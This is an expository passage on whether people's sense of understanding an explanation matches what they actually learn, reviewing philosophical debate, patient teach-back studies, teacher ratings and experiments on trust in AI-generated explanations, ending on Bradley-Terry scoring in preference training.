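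In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which were right. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

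A longer explanation, unlike a smoother voice, adds content that an expert could have checked for errors. Most of these readers lacked the knowledge to check it, and on the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old. With a more accurate model, high confidence would be justified more often, but longer explanations could still make the remaining mistakes more convincing.

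Wording that matched the model's confidence helped, such as "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability. When Steyvers and colleagues picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These cases came from data they had already collected, so the effect still needs a direct test.

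### Telling clarity from mere ease

An evaluator can test whether an easier explanation is also a better one by keeping the content the same, varying the delivery, and measuring both how well people feel they understand the content and what they can do with it. Each person should get only one version.

Suppose a cookery school wants to explain why food cooks faster in a pressure cooker. The sealed lid traps steam, which raises the pressure, so the water boils at about 120°C instead of 100°C. One group hears a presenter say this smoothly, and another hears the same words with pauses and stumbles. Everyone rates how well they could explain it. Then they say whether potatoes in an open pan would take more or less time to boil on a high mountain, where the air pressure is lower. (They would take more, because the water boils at a lower temperature.)

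If the smooth group's average rating is 8 out of 10 and the halting group's is 6, but 60% of each group answer correctly, the smoother delivery has raised only the feeling of understanding. If instead 75% of the smooth group answer correctly, at least part of their higher rating reflects better understanding. A third version could keep the facts but leave out the words that connect them, such as "which raises the pressure, so". If fewer people then answer correctly, those words were helping people understand, not just making the explanation pleasant to hear.

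If people can pause or replay the explanation, the evaluator should also record how long they take. Otherwise two groups might get the same scores only because one of them listened twice. A second test a day later is also worthwhile, since the smooth lecture showed its advantage after that delay. The evaluator needs about 85 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

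Comparing long and short answers from a language model is harder, because cutting an answer usually removes some of its content. The evaluator can use a mix of right and wrong answers, each with a long and a short explanation, and ask people how likely each answer is to be correct. If the longer explanations raise confidence in the wrong answers as much as in the right ones, they aren't helping people find the mistakes.

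## Estimating how much a rating says about learning

Jargon, irrelevant neuroscience and smooth delivery can raise an explanation's ratings without improving what people learn from it. The usefulness of ratings depends on how much more often people report understanding when they have it than when they don't. Philosophers have argued about whether the feeling of understanding is evidence of actual understanding, and psychologists and education researchers have compared the feeling with test results.

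### The dispute over the feeling

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues against judging explanations by the feeling of understanding. He thinks this feeling is a kind of confidence, much of it produced by two well-known biases.

Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of what they expected. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterward, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they thought had happened, and lower ones to things they thought hadn't. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. Trout points out that explanations also come after the event, when the outcome already seems to have been predictable.

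He describes a rude way to demonstrate this over lunch. You tell a colleague that, according to a famous experiment, people are more likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably find this obvious and explain why. You then admit that the experimenters, John Darley and Bibb Latané, found the opposite.

The other bias is overconfidence. In 1977 Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people questions about common causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be right about 99% of the time, but people who gave those odds were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Trout takes such results to show that confidence is a bad guide to truth. People were far too confident, but they were right more often when they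 gave longer odds, so their confidence still carried some information about their accuracy.

In *Start Making Sense*, Trout also notes that the medieval theory that foul air causes disease gave people a sense of understanding, just as germ theory does now. He concludes that this feeling is a good sign of truth only when a person already has a good theory, and he doubts that it adds anything even then.

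De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, responded to Trout's challenge by defending understanding, not the feeling of it. In the 2009 volume, he says that the feeling has no role in establishing what is true. He sees understanding as a skill. According to Newman, de Regt gives the example of explaining why an aeroplane stays up. A scientist needs to know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, and the relevant facts about the plane, but must also be able to build an argument from them. De Regt's test is whether scientists can see roughly what a theory implies without doing exact calculations.

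Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005). According to Newman, he counts people as genuinely understanding something if their belief about it is at least approximately true, they have enough background knowledge, and they formed the belief by a reliable process. He doesn't mention the feeling either, so he and de Regt have little to disagree about on ratings. They disagree more about truth. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, de Regt argues that people can understand a phenomenon through a false theory if they can use it to predict what will happen. An examiner who agreed with de Regt could give full marks for a correct prediction from a false theory, but one who agreed with Trout could not.

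Two other philosophers in the 2009 volume defend the feeling of understanding. Peter Lipton thinks scientists can reasonably use it to choose between explanations. Grimm calls it conditionally reliable. As de Regt and colleagues summarise his argument, scientists are most likely to feel that they understand something when it fits the rest of what they believe. If those beliefs are accurate, the feeling will tend to be right, so people can check the feeling by checking those beliefs.

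Trout would answer that a good fit with existing beliefs is what misled Ptolemy, who placed the earth at the centre of the universe and then thought it pointless to ask why heavy things fall towards it. But Ptolemy's background beliefs were false, so this is a case where Grimm would expect the feeling to fail. The practical difficulty with Grimm's defence is that people usually ask for explanations of things they know little about.

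### Whether scientists are better judges

Ylikoski doubts that scientists are immune to the illusion of explanatory depth. If the feeling depends on background beliefs, they should be able to trust it more than other people can, at least in their own fields. But they think with the same minds as everybody else, and their training includes little about judging explanations. Journals tell them how to present data and methods but not explanations, which often stay vague in the discussion section. People in the zipper experiments could eventually compare their account with an expert's, while a scientist at the edge of a field has no expert to consult. Scientists also depend on specialists in other fields, whose understanding they can't feel.

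Ylikoski builds on the zipper experiments partly because Trout's evidence is open to dispute. Critics had challenged the methods used to argue for a general overconfidence bias, and Trout cited no studies of how well people judge explanations.

Shiffrin and colleagues add that mathematical models can strengthen the illusion in scientists, because a model that predicts well seems to explain well. Their main example is linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, which most scientists use and believe they understand. It can mislead them through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data. In figures from Canada in the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and also in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But nationally, English-speaking families had more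 (1.95 against 1.85), because 85% of the French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller, compared with 6% of the English-speaking ones. A researcher who saw only the national averages could describe them correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about language and family size.

Both works argue from general reasons and examples, and neither reports an experiment in which scientists rated their understanding and then took a test. Trout cites a 1986 study that comes closer, in which Max Henrion and Fischhoff examined physicists' published estimates of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Later measurements showed that the physicists' margins of error were often too narrow. But overconfidence about a number may not be the same as overconfidence about an explanation, so the claim about scientists is plausible but largely untested.

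### Two videos about force

For novices, there is a more direct test. Many people believe that an object needs a force to keep it moving, and that a moving object stores force until it runs out. Physicists say that a force changes an object's motion. A golf ball rolling across grass slows down because of friction, and without friction or any other force it would keep rolling at the same speed. But the mistaken ideas fit everyday experience, since a bicycle soon stops when the rider stops pedalling.

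Some online videos teach these mistakes. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) describes a German video that tells viewers a car "has got a lot of force". By June 2021 the video had nearly 600,000 views, with 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos, each a little over two minutes long. Both videos had the same stick figures, male voice and golf ball, and their scripts had similar readability scores. In the correct video, a force makes an object accelerate, and the ball stops because of friction. In the incorrect one, fast and heavy objects have a lot of force, and the ball stops when its stored force runs out.

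The researchers randomly assigned the videos to first-semester students at a German university who were training to teach in elementary schools. Of the 149 who took part, 69 saw the mistaken video and 80 saw the correct one. Most had not studied physics in their last three years of school.

Before and after the video, the students answered nine multiple-choice questions. Each had two correct options and two that would appeal to someone who believed the mistaken ideas. After the video, they also said how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "I understand what force means in physics". The other statements covered whether the video was correct and clear, and whether the student needed to learn more about force.

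| | Mistaken video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct options chosen, before | 48% | 45% |
| Correct options chosen, after | 50% | 63% |
| Mistaken options chosen, before | 34% | 33% |
| Mistaken options chosen, after | 65% | 35% |
| Belief in having understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Students who watched the mistaken video chose nearly twice the share of mistaken options as those who watched the correct one, but they were just as convinced that they had understood. The difference of 0.05 between the two groups' average ratings could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.2 of a point in either direction. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the mistaken video to leave students *more* convinced that they had understood. It didn't, but both averages were so close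 to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference.

The students who saw the mistaken video had learned what it taught, so their ratings accurately reflected how well they had taken in its message, but not whether the message was true. Grimm's account would predict roughly this, since the video agreed with beliefs the students had formed by riding bicycles and kicking balls.

The experiment has some limits. The published score averages all ten statements, so it mixes the students' opinions of the video with their opinions of their own understanding. The students may also have trusted the video more because they saw it in a university study. And although the ratings could not be used to tell the two videos apart, the more confident students within each group may still have scored higher.

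### What one report is worth

A report of understanding is weaker evidence of actual understanding the more often people who don't understand make the same report. Suppose 200 people hear an explanation and half understand it. Of those who understand it, 90% feel that they do, and 60% of the rest also feel that they understand it.

| | Feel that they understand | Don't feel that they understand | Total |
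|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Don't understand | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

If you pick one of the 200 at random, the chance that this person understands is 50%. If the person then says that they understand, you can narrow the possibilities to the 150 people who would say so, of whom 90 really do. The chance rises to 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

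(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

In this example, a report of confusion is much more informative. Only 10 of the 50 people who don't feel that they understand actually understand, so such a report lowers the chance that someone understands from 50% to 20%. A teacher with pupils like these should take complaints of confusion seriously and check claims of understanding with a question.

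The estimate also depends on how many people understand the explanation. If it were harder and only one person in five understood it, a person's report of understanding would raise the chance that they had understood it from 20% to just 27%.

**Comparing two explanations.** Call the explanation above A, and suppose that a better one, B, gets 70% of people to understand. If people who understand and people who don't each report understanding at the same rates as before, 75% will report understanding A and 81% will report understanding B. The 20-point difference in understanding becomes a six-point difference in the ratings. Now suppose that a more polished presenter delivers A, and that among people who don't understand it, the share who feel they do rises from 60% to 75%. Then 82.5% will report understanding A, so the worse explanation will get the higher rating. Asking ten times as many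 people would only measure the same misleading percentages more precisely.

### Correlations between judging and knowing

Real studies seldom report percentages like these. In a typical experiment, people read several short texts, predict how well they will do on a test about each one, and then take the tests. The researchers correlate each person's predictions with their scores, which shows whether people can tell which texts they understood best.

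In 2020 Anja Prinz, Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer combined 66 studies of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.24. This means, roughly, that a reader who feels surer of one text than of another will do better on that text about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because many of the tests were short. A test of five or six questions measures understanding imprecisely, which weakens its correlation with anything else.

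Comparing different people gives a slightly better result. In 2010 Traci Sitzmann and three colleagues combined 166 studies of courses and training in which learners had assessed their own knowledge. After correction for measurement error, these assessments correlated more strongly with how satisfied learners were with the course (0.51) than with how much they had learned (0.34). The invented figures in the illustration give a correlation of about 0.35, so they are not too pessimistic.

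In five studies published in 2022, Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo found that people who were more satisfied with an explanation thought they had learned more from it and were more curious about related questions. When the researchers changed how much people believed they had learned, satisfaction changed with it. But the studies that included multiple-choice or recall tests found only weak evidence that more satisfied people had actually learned more.

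That makes satisfaction a weaker sign of learning than self-assessed knowledge, which is already fairly weak. If satisfaction is connected with learning only through self-assessed knowledge, the two correlations multiply, and Sitzmann's figures give 0.51 × 0.34, or about 0.17. The estimate is rough because her studies covered whole courses and people can also be satisfied for other reasons, but it fits Liquin and Lombrozo's difficulty in finding a clear relationship.

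### Student ratings of teachers

Many universities ask students to rate their teachers at the end of a course, and some use the results to decide promotions. The most informative studies use large courses in which several teachers each teach a section and all the students take the same exam. If ratings reflect learning, the sections with the highest-rated teachers should do best on the exam.

In 1981 Peter Cohen combined the existing studies of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.43. Defenders of student ratings relied on that result for decades. But in 2017 Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez showed that the high correlations came mostly from studies with few sections. Chance can easily produce a large correlation in such studies, and journals are more likely to publish the striking results. With newer and larger studies included, they estimated that ratings account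 for at most 1% of the variation in learning between sections, a correlation of no more than about 0.1.

Teachers who follow the same syllabus and prepare students for the same exam may not differ much in how much their students learn, in which case ratings would have little difference to detect. So although Uttl's result shows that a university can't use ratings to rank competent teachers, it doesn't show that students would fail to notice a terrible one.

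Another difficulty is that students can choose their teachers. Scott Carrell and James West avoided this problem in 2010 by using records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Students in different sections of a course take the same exams, and many must then take more advanced courses that build on it.

Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get higher ratings, but the students of highly rated professors tended to do worse in later courses. In calculus, students of less experienced professors did better in the first course but worse in later ones. This may be because some professors concentrated on what the first exam would cover, which pleased students and raised their marks, while others taught the subject more broadly. In 2014, Michela Braga and two colleagues found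 a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where teachers who improved their students' later grades got lower ratings.

These results suggest that tests, like ratings, can mislead. At the Air Force Academy, teachers whose students did worse later tended to have higher ratings and better student scores on the first exam.

### Learning from chatbots

In a field experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used only their notes and textbooks, some also had a chatbot that answered whatever they asked, and some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without one, and those with the hints solved 127% more. All the pupils then took an exam without a chatbot. Those who had practised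 with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while those who had been given hints scored about the same.

The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used the hints overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Both groups seem to have judged their learning by how well the practice went.

Felt and tested learning can also improve together. In another experiment from 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson in an active class and another at home with a chatbot tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. Unlike the ordinary chatbot in Turkey, this tutor took students through carefully prepared problems one step at a time. Feeling engaged isn't the same as believing one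 has learned, but a developer who chose the lesson these students rated higher would have chosen the one that taught them more.

Both experiments used versions of GPT-4, which is now an old model. A better model would make fewer mistakes in mathematics and physics, but that alone wouldn't stop pupils from mistaking the chatbot's success at a problem for their own.

### Getting a more informative rating

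If Grimm is right that the feeling of understanding is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it, expertise should make it more reliable. There is some evidence for this. Neuroscience experts resisted irrelevant remarks about the brain, and Harvard students who knew more physics judged their learning more accurately. But Trout cites studies in which physicists, economists and demographers were overconfident even about their own subjects. Experts may therefore be better than novices at telling a good explanation from a bad one, but still too confident in both.

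Trout mentions a 1987 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which intensive feedback removed people's overconfidence. He thinks it offers little hope, because hardly anyone gets feedback like that in ordinary life. Job interviewers, for example, never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Trout reports that unstructured interviews make predictions about how applicants will do worse, and that interviewers still trust these interviews.

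This is a good argument about interviewers and perhaps about scientists, but an evaluator can arrange for feedback. After each rating, raters can answer a question about the explanation and see at once whether they were right. Weather forecasters get similar feedback every day, and in the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Explanations may be harder to judge than rain. Ylikoski doubts that people can learn to judge them, because research on reading comprehension shows that calibration is hard to improve.

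**Delay** is easier to arrange. In a 2003 experiment by Keith Thiede and two colleagues, students read several texts and rated how well they understood each one. One group wrote five keywords for each text right after reading it, a second wrote the keywords only after reading all the texts, and a third wrote none. The average correlation between ratings and test scores was about 0.3 for the first group, 0.7 for the second, and 0.4 for the third.

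The likely reason is that people who have just read a text can produce keywords from short-term memory, whether or not they understood it. After a delay, they have to recall what the text was about, and by trying they find out what they remember. Suppose waiting also helped people judge explanations, and cut the share who wrongly felt they understood from 60% to 30%. If the other figures in the illustration stayed the same, a report of understanding would then raise the chance that someone understood from 50% to 75%.

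## Testing what people can do after an explanation

A test of understanding can be as easy as repeating a list or as hard as working out an unfamiliar problem. Harder tests usually reveal more, but an explainer can raise people's scores on any of them without helping them understand.

Suppose Maria breaks her wrist and a doctor puts it in a cast. The doctor explains that the cast holds the bone still while it heals. Her wrist will swell for the first few days, and because the cast can't stretch, the swelling may squeeze the nerves and blood vessels. She should come back at once if her fingers go numb, turn pale or blue, or hurt more and more.

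### Recall and re-explaining

The easiest test is recall. If Maria can list the symptoms she should come back for, she has absorbed the instructions and can act on them. But she could list them without knowing how a cast can cause numb fingers. A doctor could improve her recall by dropping the explanation and repeating the list three times. That may be sensible in a hurry, but it wouldn't teach her why the symptoms matter.

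To re-explain the danger in her own words, Maria has to connect the steps. She might say that the swollen wrist has no room to grow, so it gets squashed against the cast and the blood can't reach her hand. (Re-explaining is also the task that lowered people's ratings of how well they understood zippers.) The test can miss people who understand but express themselves badly, and it depends on the marker, who may fill in the gaps in a fluent answer. An explainer can exploit this by giving people one neat sentence to repeat, such as "plaster doesn't give", so the marker should then ask why that matters.

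### Teach-back

Doctors and nurses use a check called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain in their own words what they have heard, then explain it again if something is missing or wrong.

Clinicians can't rely on patients to report what they have missed. *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (Engel, Heisler and colleagues, 2009) compared medical records with interviews of 140 people after emergency visits, mostly patients and some of their carers. In at least one of four areas, such as the diagnosis or the care needed at home, 78% gave answers that didn't completely agree with the record. Some of these gaps may have been small, but people noticed any difficulty only 20% of the time when they had a gap. *Patients Understanding of their Diagnosis and Treatment Plans During Discharge* reports that in another emergency ward, about half of the patients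 said they understood their condition, but only 7% could name their drugs.

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) studied 483 patients at a Dutch emergency department. About half had an ordinary discharge, and the others also did teach-back with a nurse, which took 1 minute 39 seconds on average. A researcher then asked everyone about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to return. Immediately after discharge, 49% of the ordinary group gave an incomplete answer to at least one question, compared with 12% of the teach-back group. Two to four days later, the figures were 53% and 34%.

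Teach-back's advantage shrank from 37 percentage points to 19 within days. The first result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the nurses had just rehearsed the same four topics with the patients. The hospital also introduced teach-back only after the ordinary group had finished, so other differences between the two periods may have contributed to the advantage.

In 37% of all the discharge conversations, the doctor never told the patient when to return. Mahajan and colleagues didn't ask patients about topics the doctor had skipped. A test based on medical records could mistake the doctor's omission for the patient's failure to understand.

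A hospital that relied on patient ratings could miss the benefit of teach-back. *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction* (Griffey, Shin and colleagues, 2015), a randomised trial, found that teach-back helped patients with limited health literacy understand their medication, self-care and follow-up instructions. But it didn't make them more satisfied or make them feel that they understood more. The *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* reports seven studies that found better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction when patients received teach-back. Patients in one study found it "condescending".

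The systematic review *Teach-back* reports that the method was effective in 95% of studies. However, most of them measured learning immediately afterwards, and the Dutch results suggest that the advantage is largest then.

### Predictions, what-if questions and transfer

**A prediction** applies the explanation to a new situation. For example, Maria could be asked how her cast will fit in two weeks, when the swelling has gone. It will be looser, and may no longer hold the bone still. The doctor didn't mention this, so Maria has to work it out, though she could also guess or remember a friend's loose cast. An explainer could also raise her score by teaching her a rule of thumb, such as "casts loosen with time", that gives the right answer without a reason. The test works better if it also asks for the reason and includes cases where the rule of thumb fails.

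**A what-if question** changes part of the mechanism, such as "What if the doctor had cut the cast open along its length?" The gap could widen as the wrist swelled, so the pressure would rise less. Such questions closely fit Ylikoski's definition of understanding because they test whether Maria knows what depends on what. They don't show whether she would think of the question herself. If the explainer knows the questions beforehand, they can include the answers in the explanation, and the test then measures only recall. So the evaluator should hide the questions from the explainer and write new ones for each round.

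**A transfer test** poses a different problem that the same reasoning solves. For example, Maria could be asked what her son should do first if he jams his finger while wearing a ring. He should take the ring off before the finger swells, because a ring, like a cast, can't stretch. If Maria works this out from what she learned about casts, she has grasped the principle. She could also understand casts well and still fail the test because she didn't see that rings pose the same problem.

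She may also have known about rings already. The evaluator can check by asking a similar question before the explanation, or by comparing her with people who never heard it. An explainer can also raise transfer scores by drilling people on problems like those in the test. This matters more when developers use transfer tests as a reward in training.

### Delayed tests and decisions

Maria needs to remember the explanation on her second night at home, so testing her as she leaves the hospital is too early to show whether she will. Evaluators can delay any of these tests. A delayed test alone doesn't show whether a person forgot the explanation or never understood it, so it is best to test people soon after the explanation and again later. An explainer could raise the later scores by sending a reminder on the morning of the test. Some people also drop out before the second test, as 72 of the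 483 Dutch patients did.

The most practical test is whether people make good decisions. Maria should go back to the hospital if her fingers go numb at two in the morning, but she can stay in bed if the skin under her cast itches a little. A doctor who says "come back if anything worries you" will bring in more of the patients with numb fingers, but also many with itches. The evaluator has to count both the patients who stay home when they should come in and those who come in when they could stay home.

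Good decisions don't always require understanding. Maria could make both of these decisions correctly from a list, though she couldn't use the list to answer the question about cutting the cast open. Correct decisions may be enough for the hospital, but a medical school would want its students to understand them too.

Testing people on decisions they make with an AI system's advice has a similar weakness. If the system is right three times out of four, an explanation that persuades people to always follow the advice will give them a score of 75%. Studies that use this test therefore need to report separately how people do when the system is wrong.

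### Preferred explanations and missed errors

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people decide whether photographed meals contained more than a certain share of fat. A simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time gave advice with two kinds of explanation. One listed the ingredients the system had recognised, and the other showed four meals it treated as similar. In one case the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could discover the mistake by comparing the pictures.

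Of the 65 people who saw both kinds, 63% preferred the lists, and on average they also trusted the system more when it gave lists. But when the system was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the lists. When the system was right, the kind of explanation made little difference. They felt they understood the advice about equally well with either kind of explanation.

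In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers instead of making their own decisions. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time most preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the system's answer, but can ignore it when making a decision. A prediction test can therefore be a poor substitute for a decision test, even when the explanations are the same.

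*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. The experiment used results from 199 people, who had to find the ingredient in a meal that was highest in carbohydrates and replace it. Some saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these three designs.

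| | No AI advice | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos conclude that when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The averages fit this, but the differences in liking and trust between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance. The conclusion rests more on a correlation, in which people who gave higher ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Liking fell more clearly, from 3.75 to 3.44, among people who said they enjoy hard thinking, although the designs helped them at least as much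 as they helped others.

Making people think first didn't improve their results across all the meals. They caught more of the AI's errors, but apparently also rejected more of its good suggestions. Which design is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad suggestion than to reject a good one.

### False trust in answers to science problems

People often ask a language model about things they can't check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, imitated this situation with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged whether a model's answers to eight hard problems were correct. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

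The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

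false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
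| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

False trust was highest with no explanation. According to the paper's introduction, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but by the paper's own definition they reduced it. One-sided explanations did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

Suppose the model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. At the rates in this experiment, people who see only the answers accept about 60 right ones and 54 wrong ones, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 47%. People who see one-sided explanations accept 74 right ones and 58 wrong ones. False trust falls to 44%, even though they accept four more wrong answers.

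False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as with the one-sided explanations, false trust would fall from 44% to 8%, even though people would be no better at spotting errors. An evaluator comparing an old model with a newer, more accurate one should therefore look at the share of wrong answers that people accept.

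Two-sided arguments gave the lowest false trust, but with 25 people per group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. The plausible range for false trust was about 32% to 50% with two-sided arguments and 38% to 57% with no explanation. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems showed that people made fewer correct judgments when they saw only the answer than when they saw both sides, and accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones. Simpler comparisons of the percentages couldn't rule out chance in either case.

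The one-sided explanation was the most popular, and people who read it accepted the most wrong answers. However, the researchers asked whether the explanation helped people understand how the model had reached its answer, which is a different question from whether the answer was right. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. With two-sided arguments, people judged more answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful (64%) than when they didn't (51%).

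### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

Ratings and performance can also agree. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. All of them saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. Some also saw the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the model gave to each option.

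| Shown with the answer | Correct answers | Corrected the AI's errors | Felt understanding (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% | – | – |
| AI explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |

The model's explanations got the highest ratings and also helped people most in using its correct answers and catching its errors. Only the people who saw these explanations did better than the model itself, which scored 60%, and they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences in trust could be due to chance.

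Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 49%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after they saw the explanation.

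Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but that readers have to translate them back into shapes for a visual puzzle. An LSAT question also gives readers the whole argument, so they can check each step of the explanation against it, which probably matters too. The experiments can't establish either reason, because the models differed as well as the tasks. The models used for the puzzles were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised image model, both much weaker than current systems.

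### A study that measured only the feeling

Some researchers still collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at seven charts that showed what had influenced an AI system's predictions. They saw each chart once alone and once with a language model's explanation. Agreement with "I understand how the model works" was 0.35 higher on a 5-point scale when the chart came with an explanation, and trust in the prediction was 0.26 higher.

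Participants did not have to interpret a chart or decide whether a prediction was right. The results therefore can't show whether they understood the charts better or had good reason to trust the predictions more. Almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in felt understanding, so if participants were wrong to feel they understood more, their extra trust may have been misplaced too.

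One explanation also gave people a reason for trust that was unrelated to reading the picture. The picture showed a circuit board with a suspected fault marked in yellow, and the explanation ended by reporting that such pictures had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Truss and colleagues could have asked whether the yellow area shows what kind of fault the board has. The explanation had said that it doesn't, so people's answers would have shown who understood that point.

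### When ratings and tests agree

Ratings and tests are most likely to agree when people can check an explanation before they rate it. The LSAT readers had the argument in front of them, but most of the people judging the science answers had little besides how convincing the text sounded. In the science experiment, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time if they said they already knew the solution, and 47% of the time if they said they couldn't solve the problem.

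It also helps if the rating and the test are about the same thing. Maria's answer to "How well could you explain why your fingers might go numb?" should predict her re-explanation better than her satisfaction with the visit does. The rating and the test may still disagree if the better method is slower or more demanding, as teach-back is. But they don't have to. The people learning to write fencing equations liked their Socratic tutor, which also helped them correct their mistakes as they went.

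An evaluator with thousands of explanations to judge can collect both ratings and test results for a small random sample, making sure it includes some explanations that are fluent but wrong. If the explanations with higher ratings also lead to better test results, the evaluator can reasonably use ratings alone for the rest. The evaluator needs a new sample if the explainer, subject or audience changes.

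## Training an explainer on ratings

Preference training deliberately changes the explainer, so ratings that tracked understanding before training may not track it afterwards. How much ratings and understanding diverge depends on how the training uses people's choices and on what people were responding to when they chose.

### From choices to scores

In preference training, the reward model gives every explanation a score, based on people's picks between pairs of explanations (two accounts of why salt melts the ice on a path, say). The usual way to work out the scores relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If explanation A has the score *a* and explanation B has the score *b*, the chance that a person picks A is

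P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead it is 88%.

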